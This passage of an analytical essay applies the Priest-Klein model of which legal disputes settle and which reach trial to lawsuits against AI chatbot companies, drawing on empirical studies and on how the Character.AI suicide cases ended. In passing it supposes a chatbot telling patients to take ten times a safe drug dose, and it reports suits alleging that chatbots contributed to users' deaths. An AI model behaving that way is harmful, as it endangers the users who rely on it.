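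If the model is right, the worst cases of corporate fault are among the least likely to reach a jury. Suppose a chatbot tells patients to take ten times the safe dose of a drug, and internal emails show that the company knew about the problem. Both sides expect the plaintiff to win, so they settle, and the public may never see the emails. A conversation that experts could argue about for days has a better chance of a public trial. (The line measures legal fault, so a bad failure by a company that took every reasonable precaution could lie well to the left of the standard.)

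The model greatly simplifies bargaining. It assumes that the parties always settle when a settlement would suit them both, though in practice people hold out for more and talks fail. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, point out that it also assumes every plaintiff can credibly threaten to go to trial. In the weak case, the plaintiff would have to spend $150,000 for a 2.2% chance of winning $1 million. A defendant who doubted the plaintiff would do that could refuse to pay anything.

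### Five hypotheses, often confused

People who cite Priest and Klein often have different claims in mind. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* separates five.

| Hypothesis | What it claims | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiff win rate (the share of tried cases that plaintiffs win) approaches 50%, provided the two sides have equal stakes. | Proved |
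| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the plaintiff win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | True when estimates are very accurate, otherwise only sometimes |
| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. | Proved for the limit |
| No inferences | The plaintiff win rate reveals nothing about the law or the people who apply it. | Disputed |

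Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman proved them 32 years later, but they needed to assume that the density of disputes along the line is bounded (no infinite pile-up at one point), strictly positive (no stretch without disputes) and continuous (no sudden jumps). When the parties' estimates are very accurate, only disputes very near the standard go to trial. A continuous density is almost flat over such a short stretch, so about as many disputes lie just to the right of the standard as just to the left, and plaintiffs win about half of the trials.

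An invented example shows how slowly the win rate reaches that level. Suppose the disputes themselves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and plaintiffs would win 20% of them if all went to trial. The stakes are equal and the threshold is still 25 points.

| Typical error (*σ*) | Disputes that reach trial | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
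| 0.2 | 5% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 46% |

Every win rate in the table is closer to 50% than the underlying 20% is, consistent with the fifty-percent bias hypothesis. Lee and Klerman proved that the hypothesis holds at any level of accuracy if the distribution of disputes is symmetric and "log-concave", a condition that the bell curve meets. They also showed that neither property is enough by itself.

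Only about 1% of American cases went to trial, so Priest and Klein inferred that 99% settled and that parties predicted outcomes accurately enough for plaintiffs to win close to 50% of trials. But judges end many cases by ruling on motions. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* puts the settlement rate at about two thirds in the US and at 20% or lower in many other countries. If those figures are right, parties predict outcomes much less accurately than Priest and Klein supposed, and there is little reason to expect win rates near 50%.

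Suits over chatbots probably belong near the top of the table. Lee and Klerman count misreadings of the law among the errors that *σ* covers, and the law here is new. There has been no finding of liability for a death or injury so far, so lawyers on both sides have little basis for predicting a verdict. The first verdicts should make later ones easier to predict. Fewer cases would then reach trial, and with equal stakes the win rate would move toward 50%, even if the chatbots had not changed.

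The continuity assumption can fail too. If many drivers keep their speed just under the limit, disputes will cluster just on the defendant's side of the standard, and defendants will win most trials however accurate the estimates become. The same could happen if AI companies do only what a safety rule requires.

### When the company has more to lose

So far, the defendant loses exactly what the plaintiff gains. Often the defendant stands to lose more. Lee and Klerman give the example of product liability, where a judgment can damage a company's reputation or help plaintiffs in other cases. To allow for this, let a defeat cost the defendant *αJ* instead of *J*. The condition for a trial becomes:

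**Pp − αPd > (C − S) / J**

(Lee and Klerman attach *α* to the plaintiff's stake instead, so a defendant with more to lose has an *α* below 1 in their proofs and above 1 here.)

Suppose a company faces a $1 million suit and has 80 similar ones pending. If it loses, settling each of the others will cost $25,000 more, or $2 million in all. Its total loss would be $3 million, so *α* is 3.

The close case now settles. The plaintiff still puts its chance of winning at 50% and the company puts it at 16%, but 50 − 3 × 16 is only 2 points, below the threshold of 25. The company would pay up to $605,000 to avoid a trial, and the plaintiff would accept as little as $375,000. But if the plaintiff puts its chance at 40% and the company puts it at 2%, then 40 − 3 × 2 is 34 points, and the case goes to trial.

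With these numbers, the company will never go to trial if it sees a 25% or greater chance of losing, however confident the plaintiff is. With equal stakes, the cut-off would be 75%. A company that faces many similar suits may therefore settle the ones it could lose and try the ones it expects to win. When both sides' estimates are very accurate, plaintiffs in this example win about 24% of trials instead of 50%. Repeated trial wins by an AI company would then be weak evidence that its product is safe.

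*α* is hard to estimate for any real company. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, inferred from data on court cases that defendants have the higher stakes in tort cases, which include most injury suits. But in AI cases the plaintiffs' side also has extra stakes, because a few law firms represent many of the plaintiffs and a win in one case would help them in the rest. Those other cases may not matter much to a grieving parent, who has only one case and has the final say on whether to settle it.

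Some plaintiffs want more than money. If a family values a public verdict at more than $250,000 on top of the damages, the threshold in the example no longer applies, and the family will go to trial even when both sides are certain it will win. Lee and Klerman show that once the plaintiff's extra stake exceeds the savings from settling, the win rate in the limit jumps to 100%. A few determined families could therefore bring to public trial the cases of clear-cut failure that would otherwise settle quietly.

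### When one side knows more

In the Priest-Klein model, both sides are equally well informed and disagree by chance. Most economists who study settlement now prefer models in which one side knows the true chance that the plaintiff will win, while the other knows only how common strong and weak cases are. These models make different predictions about which cases go to trial.

In Lucian Bebchuk's 1984 model, the defendant knows its chance of losing at trial but the plaintiff doesn't, and the plaintiff makes one take-it-or-leave-it settlement demand. Suppose half of all defendants have an 80% chance of losing and half have a 20% chance. Damages are $1 million, a trial costs each side $150,000 and settling is free. A trial would cost the high-risk defendants an average of $950,000 and the low-risk ones an average of $350,000.

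Every defendant would pay a demand of $350,000, but only the high-risk half would pay $950,000. The higher demand still brings in $500,000 on average, because a trial against a low-risk defendant is worth $50,000 to the plaintiff after costs. The plaintiff therefore chooses the higher demand, and only low-risk defendants go to trial. Plaintiffs win 20% of these trials, though they would have won 50% if every case had been tried. The cases that reach court therefore favour the side with better information, rather than being close.

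In Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's 1986 model, the informed side makes the offer instead. A defendant who is likely to lose would like to bluff by offering as little as an innocent one would. To make bluffing risky, the plaintiff turns down low offers more often than high ones. Cases in the original model differ in the size of the damages, but later papers adapted it to cases that differ in the plaintiff's chance of winning. *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (Gelbach 2013, working paper, last revised 2016) gives a formula for that version. With the same costs and damages as above, a defendant with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial 49% of the time, and one with a 20% chance goes 93% of the time.

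Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, concluded that the better-informed side generally wins more often. Plaintiffs should therefore win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs know more. Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, also modeled the defendant's earlier choice of whether to take care. Careless defendants know they are at fault and settle more often, so careful defendants are overrepresented at trial. Plaintiffs therefore generally win less than half of trials, although they can win more than half if the stakes are low and most defendants are careless.

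AI companies probably know more about their models than the people who sue them do. They have their own test results and know what their staff warned them about and when. Discovery narrows the gap, though the parties have several chances to settle before then. But the plaintiff usually knows more about the user's life and state of mind, which matter a lot in a dispute over what caused a death.

Klerman and colleagues studied disputes in which each side has some information about the case and some of it is shared. They found that close cases are still the most likely to go to trial, but that the win rate can be far from 50%. When one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can set the terms so that it settles nearly all of the cases it would probably lose, and it wins more than half of the rest. So even if companies won most trials, the evidence might have favoured them only slightly in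 each one.

A company may win most of its trials because it has more at stake than the plaintiffs, because it knows more than they do, or because most claims against it are weak. A low plaintiff win rate fits all three explanations. Tracking the win rate as trials become rarer might help separate some of them. According to *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, the rate should move toward 50% if the parties disagree by chance, and toward 0 or 100% if one side knows more.

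In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) proved that a simple model in which one side knows more than the other can produce any plaintiff win rate at trial. In the example above, plaintiffs win 20% of trials because only the low-risk defendants go to trial, and they have a 20% chance of losing. If the two groups' chances of losing were 60% and 95% instead of 20% and 80%, the plaintiff would still do better by making the higher demand, but plaintiffs would win 60% of trials. Shavell also showed that, whatever the win rate at trial, the settled cases could have had any other win rate had they been tried.

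Gelbach extended the result to models in which neither side is better informed overall and the parties settle by Priest and Klein's own rule. In one version of the example, both sides correctly agree on the winner in almost every dispute. In the few others, each side is certain it will win, and only those disputes go to trial. The plaintiff win rate is the share of them in which the plaintiff is right, which could be any percentage, however rare such disputes become. This doesn't contradict Lee and Klerman's proof, which rests on stricter assumptions about how the parties' errors arise. But whether the win rate tends toward 50% depends on those assumptions, which nobody can easily check in a real court.

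### Whether win rates still carry information

Priest and Klein concluded that the plaintiff win rate is useless for studying the law. They reasoned that if courts become friendlier to plaintiffs, the parties notice and settle different cases, so the win rate at trial stays the same. In *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, Klerman and Lee (2014) instead found that settlement makes changes in the win rate smaller but doesn't usually eliminate them. Under a wide range of plausible assumptions, a large enough shift in favour of plaintiffs raises the win rate enough for researchers to detect it in a sample of reasonable size.

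The earlier bell curve example shows both effects. Suppose the courts relax the standard so that plaintiffs deserve to win 50% of all disputes instead of 20%. If the parties' typical error is 1, the plaintiff win rate at trial rises from 26% to 50%, and a researcher would need roughly 60 trials before the change and 60 after to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the typical error is 0.1, the win rate rises only from 46% to 50%, and the researcher would need about 2,400 trials before and 2,400 after. Klerman and Lee can be fairly optimistic because real settlement rates suggest that the parties' errors are large.

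Gelbach thinks Klerman and Lee are too optimistic. Their proof for the Priest-Klein model relies on a log-concave distribution of disputes. The bell curve meets that condition, but Student's t distribution does not, even in versions that look almost identical to a bell curve on a graph. Nobody has measured how disputes are distributed along Priest and Klein's imaginary line, so nobody knows whether the condition holds. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because Klerman and Lee's result can hold without log-concavity, and two nearly identical distributions should usually produce nearly identical win rates.

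Gelbach's objection to the one-sided models is more serious because it includes an example in which the law becomes more favorable to plaintiffs but they win less often. Defendants again know their chances, and the plaintiff makes a single demand. The table uses invented numbers for the example, with damages still at $1 million and trial costs still at $150,000 a side.

| Defendant's chance of losing | Before the change | After the change |
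|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 in 12 defendants, who go to trial | 1 in 12, who go to trial |
| 50% | 4 in 12, who go to trial | 7 in 12, who settle |
| 90% | 4 in 12, who settle | 4 in 12, who settle |
| Plaintiff win rate if every dispute went to trial | 53% | 61% |
| Plaintiff win rate at trial | 35% | 20% |

Before the change, the plaintiff does best by demanding $1.05 million, which only the defendants with a 90% chance of losing will pay. Afterward, so many defendants have a 50% chance of losing that the plaintiff does better by lowering the demand to $650,000 and settling with them too. Only the strongest defendants then go to trial, so someone who looked only at verdicts would conclude that the law had turned against plaintiffs.

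Klerman and Lee rule out such cases by assuming that, when the law changes, the share of a type of case must grow proportionally more the stronger that type is for the plaintiff. The table violates this assumption because the share of middling cases grows by three quarters while the share of the strongest cases doesn't grow at all. They acknowledge that a weaker assumption wouldn't be enough. Gelbach replies that their assumption is hardly different from assuming that selection effects are too small to matter.

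In Hylton's 2000 model, the plaintiff win rate may fall if courts mistakenly blame careful defendants more often, because careless defendants become more eager to settle and a larger share of the defendants left at trial were careful.

In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, Klerman and Lee call the no-inferences hypothesis largely false, but they are defending their own position, so the paper isn't an independent verdict. They have shown that the win rate can carry information about the law, and Gelbach has shown that a researcher can't tell from the win rate alone whether it does so in a particular court. That would require evidence about the cases that settled.

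Even Klerman and Lee's more hopeful view is about what the law is, not how often anything goes wrong. Suppose an AI company cut its failures by 90%, and the remaining disputes had the same stakes and the same mix of strong and weak cases. There would be about a tenth as many trials, but plaintiffs would win the same share.

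## What tests on real courts have found

Theories of selection make claims about settled cases, which researchers can rarely see. Comparing them with tried cases requires an unusual source, such as an insurer's private files or a court that ruled on cases even after they had settled.

The most famous prediction, that plaintiffs win about half of trials, is even harder to test. It should hold exactly only at the point where every case would settle, leaving no trials to count. It also assumes that both sides have equal stakes, but courts don't record what a verdict is worth to each side. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, most researchers have ignored these problems and checked whether plaintiffs won half of the trials in their data. Nearly all of them found that plaintiffs did not, but even if the theory is right, unequal stakes or the parties' inaccurate predictions could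 explain that result.

A theory with this many exceptions can fit almost any result. Gelbach showed how to rewrite Shavell's model, in which one side knows more than the other, as a generalised version of Priest and Klein's, so evidence for one may fit the other equally well. In *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?*, Chang and Hubbard (2018) set a rule to limit this problem. They would use unusual stakes or information to explain a result that didn't fit the model only if they had a reason in advance to expect those factors in that type of case.

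### Malpractice claims that settled and claims that went to trial

The most direct comparison uses the files of malpractice insurers. For *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) had doctors review a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers that covered about 33,000 physicians. The sample included both settled and tried claims, so the reviewers could judge both by the same standard. They scored from 1 to 6 how confident they were that a medical error had injured the patient, and the study counted a score of 4 or more as an error.

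In 1,404 of the claims, the reviewers found an injury and decided whether there had been an error. They saw an error in 889 of these (63%) and none in 515 (37%). Only 10% of the claims with an error reached a trial verdict, compared with 23% of the claims without one.

Of the 208 claims that went to trial, 91 (44%) involved an error, compared with 63% of all the claims. A researcher who had only trial records would wrongly conclude that most malpractice claims were groundless.

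Payments matched the reviewers' judgments fairly well. Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and 28% of the claims without one. The share of claims paid rose at every step of the confidence scale, from 19% where reviewers saw little or no evidence of error to 84% where they were virtually certain of it.

The study's counts can also be read in the other direction, to see what each ending implies about whether there was an error.

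| How the claim ended | Claims | Share with an error, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment out of court | 748 | 82% |
| No payment and no trial | 448 | 41% |
| Plaintiff won at trial | 50 | 78% |
| Defendant won at trial | 158 | 33% |

A payment out of court was about as good a sign of an error as a plaintiff's victory at trial, even though a settlement involves no formal finding. The reviewers also saw an error in a third of the claims that defendants won at trial, though those juries were not necessarily wrong, since a medical error is not always negligence. These percentages depend on the share of all claims that involved errors, which was 63% here and is unknown for chatbots.

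Plaintiffs won 24% of the 208 verdicts in the table. (The win rate is 21% in another of the paper's counts, which includes a few more claims.) If every claim had gone to trial, and plaintiffs had won claims with and without errors at the same rates as in the claims that were tried, they would have won 31%. The selection of claims for trial therefore seems to have moved the win rate further from 50%. The real effect was probably larger, because the clearest errors presumably settled, and plaintiffs would have won more of those. Doctors may have won so often because they have reputations to protect, or because they usually know more than their patients about what went wrong.

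The reviewers' judgments have weaknesses. Most files had only one reviewer. When a second doctor reread a tenth of the files, the two agreed moderately well about errors (0.63 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended. Plaintiffs lost most trials, so reviewers swayed by the results would have found too few errors in the tried claims. That would exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

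Looking only at claims that ended without payment is one way to check for hindsight, since the reviewers knew that all of those plaintiffs had received nothing. Among these claims, 22% of those with an error had gone to trial, against 29% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But this check is too strict because it leaves out the claims with errors that settled for money, which are the ones that selection is supposed to keep away from trial. Hindsight could explain part of the original gap, but probably not all of it.

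### Medieval juries that ruled on settled cases

Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*, found a period when courts did rule on settled cases. In thirteenth-century England, victims of crime or their relatives brought many prosecutions themselves, and they could settle with the accused and keep the money. From 1239, royal judges sent many defendants who had settled to trial anyway. The judges didn't need the prosecutor's help because the jurors were local men who already knew something about the dispute or had at least heard rumours.

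In one case from 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and two others of wounding and imprisoning him. They settled before the trial, but the jurors still reported that Ivo had struck John with a hatchet in a quarrel over fishing and then had him jailed as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, or about $40,000 in 2011 money. In the early years of the new policy, many defendants probably settled believing that this would end the matter, so they made choices similar to those people make when courts respect settlements.

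Klerman has both the jury's verdict and the way the case ended for 240 prosecutions between 1239 and 1263.

| | Cases | Innocent | Guilty of something less | Guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 60 | 10% | 8% | 82% |
| Went to trial without a settlement | 123 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| Dropped by the prosecutor | 57 | 74% | 5% | 21% |

Of the defendants who settled, 82% were guilty as charged, compared with 37% of those who fought the case. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, which Klerman co-wrote, swaps the two figures by mistake. Its later remark that the prosecutors had a low win rate at trial makes sense only with the original figures.

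The result is what the Priest-Klein model predicts when defendants have more to lose. A convicted defendant usually paid the king a large fine, none of which went to the prosecutor, so defendants had good reason to settle any case they might lose. But defendants may have known more than their accusers, who had often not witnessed the crime. Klerman found that the figures fit that explanation too, so they can't show which theory is right.

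The records are also incomplete, with no jury verdict for 68 of the 128 cases known to have settled. If all of those defendants were innocent, only 38% of the settled group would be guilty as charged, almost the same as in the litigated group. Klerman considers this unlikely because the clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts in the dropped cases. Jurors may also have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this would have been rational only if guilty people really were more likely to settle. That is a reasonable answer, but jurors could have been mistaken about who was more likely to settle.

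Priest and Klein's model leaves out the dropped cases because it assumes that every dispute either settles or goes to trial. In Klerman's data, the cases that ended without a contested trial included both the strongest group and the weakest. A researcher using modern court records would miss this difference by grouping these cases together as "not tried".

### New York cases that show almost no selection

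Since 1957, New York courts have required lawyers who work on contingency to file a "closing statement" reporting how each case ended and how much the client received, even if the client lost or abandoned the case. The statements are confidential, but a judge gave researchers access to those filed in Manhattan and the Bronx from 2004 to 2013. In *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) found that settled and litigated cases had almost exactly the same average recovery, counting a loss as zero.

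If plaintiffs won 40% of trials and collected $500,000 each time, the average tried case would bring in $200,000, and a finding like New York's would mean that the average settlement was also about $200,000. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, found that the amounts from trials and settlements were similar in their whole distribution as well as on average. They suggest that selection effects may be small or even absent. All existing models of litigation predict some selection, so Helland, Klerman and Lee built one that does not.

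In the malpractice study, by contrast, claims that settled for money averaged $462,099, while tried claims averaged about $167,000, counting losses as zero. Plaintiffs who won at trial received far more than those who settled. The two studies' results may differ because the cases were different. The New York statements cover all sorts of injury claims, and many of those defendants may have had less to fear from a verdict than a doctor does.

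The New York result is also about money rather than fault. A strong case over a small injury can be worth as much as a weak case over a severe one. If weak cases over severe injuries went to trial and strong cases over small injuries settled, the average payments could match even though the defendants in the two groups had behaved very differently. Safety researchers care mostly about what the defendant did, so the malpractice reviewers' judgments are more useful to them than the New York payments.

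### How close win rates come to 50%

Klerman's theft cases illustrate the danger of looking only at trials. Juries convicted defendants in 56% of the theft cases that went to trial without a settlement. The defendants had more to lose, so the theory predicts a win rate below 50% for the prosecutors, and a researcher with only these cases would have counted them as evidence against it. But the conviction rate in the settled theft cases was 75%. Selection had worked in the predicted direction, from a higher starting point. (The numbers of cases were small.)

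Chang and Hubbard describe one of the stricter tests of the 50% prediction, which Theodore Eisenberg carried out in 1990. If plaintiffs had an even chance in every trial, their win rates would vary across US federal districts and types of case only as much as the results of repeated coin tosses do. Eisenberg found that the actual win rates did not fit this pattern and rejected the prediction. His result shows that plaintiffs do not win half of trials as a general rule, though Priest and Klein never claimed that they do.

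Waldfogel tested the theory more directly by comparing judges and types of case with different trial rates. If rare trials are a sign that the parties predict outcomes well, plaintiffs should win close to half of trials where trials are rare, and could win almost any share where they are common. In the federal court data Waldfogel used, the win rate was very close to 50% where about 10% of cases went to trial, and often far above or below 50% where trials were common. Waldfogel also estimated that outcomes were harder to predict in tort cases than in contract or property cases.

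Later work gave the theory weaker support. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999) estimated how unequal the stakes were and how uncertain the outcome was in several types of federal case, then used the model to predict settlement and win rates. Chang and Hubbard call the results mixed. Kessler and two co-authors (1996) examined whether unequal stakes could explain why win rates differ from 50%. According to *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, plaintiffs won 3.8 percent less often where defendants had more at stake, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Unequal information and disputes over the size of damages, among other factors, also helped explain the differences.

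Most of this evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from the same federal records. Chang and Hubbard studied 476,709 civil cases in Taiwan that ended between 2010 and 2015. They grouped the cases by type, region, procedure and level of court, then compared each group's settlement rate with its plaintiff win rate.

Win rates moved only slightly closer to 50% as settlement became more common. With debt collection cases excluded, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher went with a win rate about 1 point closer to 50%. If the relationship held over a wider range, raising Taiwan's settlement rate from 24% to 67%, similar to the US rate, would bring the win rate only about 5 points closer to 50%. In cases worth more than $75,000, Chang and Hubbard found no relationship between settlement rates and win rates.

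The kinds of case a court hears explain more about its win rate than the Priest-Klein model does. In Taiwan, plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 86% of cases that judges decided. Many of those plaintiffs were companies collecting unpaid debts, and about 70% of loan cases ended in a default judgment, typically because the borrower failed to respond.

Chang and Hubbard also tested whether win rates move away from 50% when one side has better information. They assumed that a defendant in a tort case knows more about its own conduct than the plaintiff does, while both sides in a contract case can see what happened. The win rate was about 4 points further from 50% in tort cases than in contract cases, but the result reversed when they counted a partial victory as half a win instead of a whole one.

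In laboratory experiments, researchers can control the stakes and the information. Chang and Hubbard describe one by Stanley and Coursey (1990), in which people bargained over simulated lawsuits. They settled more often when a trial was expensive and when they had more precise information about its likely outcome, as the model predicts. But Priest and Klein had assumed that the parties' errors were random, and in another experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993) found that people's estimates leaned toward their own side. The size of this bias strongly predicted failure to settle.

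### How many cases really settle

The 50% prediction is relevant to real courts only if almost every case settles, and many people believe that 95% of cases do. Helland and colleagues trace this figure to a possible misreading of a 1962 study of car insurance claims. In that study, 64% of claims settled, 32% ended with no trial and no payment, and 4% went to trial.

Helland and colleagues consider a study by Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) the most careful work on how often lawsuits settle. It found settlement rates of 57.7% and 71.6% in two federal districts. For tort cases alone, the rates were 63.8% and 87.2%. Even these rates are probably too high. Court records often show only that the plaintiff withdrew the case, which could mean that the two sides settled or that the plaintiff gave up. Eisenberg and Lanvers counted most such cases as settlements and classed fewer than 1% of all cases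 as abandoned, a share that Helland and colleagues call unrealistically low. Judges ended about 13% of the cases by ruling on motions.

Anyone who tracks AI suits through public records will face the same ambiguity. If a family withdraws its suit against a chatbot company, the company may have paid a large sum, or the family's lawyer may have read the full conversation log and concluded that the case would probably fail. The difference can matter a great deal. In Klerman's data, 82% of defendants in settled cases were guilty as charged, compared with only 21% in dropped cases.

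The New York closing statements avoid this problem because the lawyers had to report which of the two happened. They show a settlement rate of 84%, well above the usual US estimate of about two thirds. But they cover only cases with a contingency lawyer, and some of those ended before anyone filed suit.

Some courts decide a larger share of cases than Priest and Klein's basic model can explain. When both sides have equal stakes and a trial costs at least as much as a settlement, at most half of all disputes go to trial in the model, because the plaintiff is more optimistic than the defendant about the plaintiff's chances only half the time. Taiwanese judges decided 76% of the cases in Chang and Hubbard's data. Something outside the model, such as borrowers who don't respond or bargaining that breaks down, must account for many of those decisions.

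American courts are closer to the model's range but not near the limit. In the earlier bell curve example, selection moved the win rate by only 6 points when the parties' errors were large. The win rate at trial in such courts should therefore depend heavily on how strong the cases were to begin with.

### Whether changes in the win rate carry information

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* cites only one direct test of the no-inferences hypothesis, by Siegelman and Donohue (1995), who studied job discrimination suits. Siegelman and Donohue expected people who lost their jobs in a recession to bring weaker cases, because they would have more trouble finding new work and so more reason to sue. If Priest and Klein were right, the parties would settle the extra weak cases and the win rate at trial would stay the same, but Siegelman and Donohue found that it fell.

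Selection therefore did not completely hide the change, which supports Klerman and Lee's view that win rates carry some information. But Siegelman and Donohue already knew what had changed. Someone who saw only the falling win rate might have thought that employers were discriminating less, or that judges had become less favorable to workers.

A surge in publicity about chatbots could have the same effect as a recession. More people with doubtful claims might sue after seeing news reports and law firms' advertisements, and plaintiffs would then win a smaller share of trials even if the chatbots were just as dangerous as before.

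### Selection before anyone files

Nearly all of these tests start from existing claims. They compare settled claims with tried ones, or trials in one place with trials in another, and leave out everyone who was harmed but made no claim. In the New York hospital study, only about one in 65 patients injured by negligence made a claim.

The size of a claim affects which ones reach court at all. Chang and Hubbard found that as the sum in dispute grew, the plaintiff win rate in Taiwan's lower courts fell toward 50%. A likely explanation is that people bring small claims only when they are almost sure to win. If a suit costs $2,000, a $3,000 claim is worth bringing only with at least a 67% chance of success, but a $100,000 claim is worth bringing with a 2% chance. (The explanation may be incomplete, because the same logic should apply to appeals, and the pattern did not appear there.)

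Damages for a death can reach millions of dollars, so a lawyer may reasonably take a chatbot case that will probably lose. If many lawyers do this, plaintiffs may lose most of these trials, and the low win rate would be weak evidence of how often chatbots cause deaths.

People also differ in how willing they are to sue. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* assumes that lawsuits are more expensive or troublesome for some people than for others, and that this varies more among individuals than among companies. Those who find it easiest to sue are the most likely to file, and they should also be more willing to go to trial. In *The Government as Litigant*, Eisenberg and Farber (1999) tested a model of the decision to file on about 350,000 federal injury and job discrimination cases, comparing suits that involved the government with purely private ones. The results broadly supported the model.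 Plaintiffs who reach trial may therefore be unusual in their determination as well as in the strength of their claims.

The safest assumption is that selection of some kind affects AI cases, but its size and direction are unknown. Like the doctors and the medieval defendants, AI companies have a lot to lose and know things that their accusers do not. If those factors determine which claims settle, the companies will tend to settle stronger claims than the ones they fight. But the New York payments show little sign of selection, and some bereaved families may refuse to settle even the strongest cases because they want a public verdict.

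A review like the malpractice one, but of claims over chatbots, could measure this directly. Clinicians would read the full conversation logs from a random sample of closed claims, including those settled before anyone filed suit, and judge the chatbot's answers without knowing how each claim ended. The AI companies and their insurers would have to give the reviewers access to their files, as the five malpractice insurers did.

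## How AI harm cases have ended and what each ending shows

By late October 2026, no chatbot company had been found liable for a death or an injury, as Moen notes, and the largest group of suits against OpenAI was at an early stage. Other AI harm cases have ended in many ways, from a small-claims award of a few hundred dollars to a jury verdict of $243 million. The size of an award is a poor guide to how much a case establishes about what the system did.

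### A settlement after a judge let the case proceed

The only substantive ruling that Moen found in a chatbot harm case came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a "product" under product liability law. On 20 May 2025 Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and removed Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case, but she let the other claims continue.

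Conway's order, like any ruling on a motion to dismiss, contains no finding about the conversations. The complaint would have survived the motion even if its allegations were false.

On 7 January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. The court closed the case and gave them 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). They took nine months, and on 15 October the plaintiffs dismissed the case "with prejudice", meaning that they can't bring the same claims again. The docket does not include the settlement terms.

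The defendants settled four other family cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to a January report carried by the television station KEYT. Moen adds that a California probate court approved the wider "global settlement" in July and that a referee approved the individual settlements on 11 October. Courts often review settlements that involve children or a dead person's estate to make sure the terms are fair to them, but they don't investigate whether the chatbot did what the complaint alleged.

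In a November 2025 petition, two law firms that represented plaintiffs against Character.AI had mentioned "several more families" with unfiled claims against it and other chatbot makers. The petition accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The global settlement may have covered some of these families.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the day after the referee's approvals. In its court papers, the company blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that the company also had trouble bringing in revenue. The filing is evidence about the company's finances, because a richer company whose chatbot failed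 just as often could have paid the same families and stayed in business.

### Whether settling shows that a company knew

Many people treat a settlement as a confession. If the company hadn't known that its model was faulty, they reason, it would have fought.

The malpractice claims that Studdert and colleagues reviewed give this argument some support. About 69% of the claims with a medical error ended in a payment out of court, compared with about 26% of the claims without an error. A payment therefore multiplied the odds of an error by about 2.6. Suppose a researcher starts out believing that one chatbot suit in five has a real failure behind it. If the same factor applied, learning that the company had paid to settle would raise that to about two in five. (Nobody has measured the factor for chatbots.)

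But a settlement doesn't show that the company knew about an error beforehand. Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, nearly two years after Setzer's death and more than a year after its lawyers received Garcia's complaint. Its decision reflects what it thought of its prospects in court at that time. It could have expected to lose without having known of any fault while Setzer was alive.

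Cost alone can also explain a settlement. Suppose a company is 95% sure that it would win a $10 million suit, and defending the suit through trial would cost $2 million. Its expected cost of going to trial is $2.5 million, so settling for less saves money even if the company is not at fault. Bad publicity raises that figure, since a trial over a child's death can mean weeks of news coverage whatever the verdict.

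Fear of precedent gives AI companies another reason to settle. A ruling that an AI company was directly liable for a death or injury could lead to more suits, as a lawyer points out in ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. In the Priest-Klein model, a company with more at stake than the plaintiff is more willing to settle the cases it might lose. And when a company settles with several families at once, as Character Technologies did, the agreement shows little about what the company thought of any one child's conversations.

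The first trial over social media addiction counts against the idea that settling is a sign of guilt. The plaintiff sued four companies. Snap and TikTok settled shortly before the trial, while Meta and Google's YouTube went to trial and were found negligent by the jury. Someone who judged guilt by which companies settled would have had no reason to suspect Meta or YouTube.

American courts don't treat a settlement as a confession either. Under Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a settlement offer to prove that a claim is valid. The committee that drafted the rule wanted to encourage compromise, and also noted that an offer may come from a desire for peace. A similar rule covers repairs that a company makes after an accident. After the Setzer suit, Character.AI changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots, according to The Star's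 *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026). The change shows that the company was able to keep children out, but not whether it had seen a need to do so earlier.

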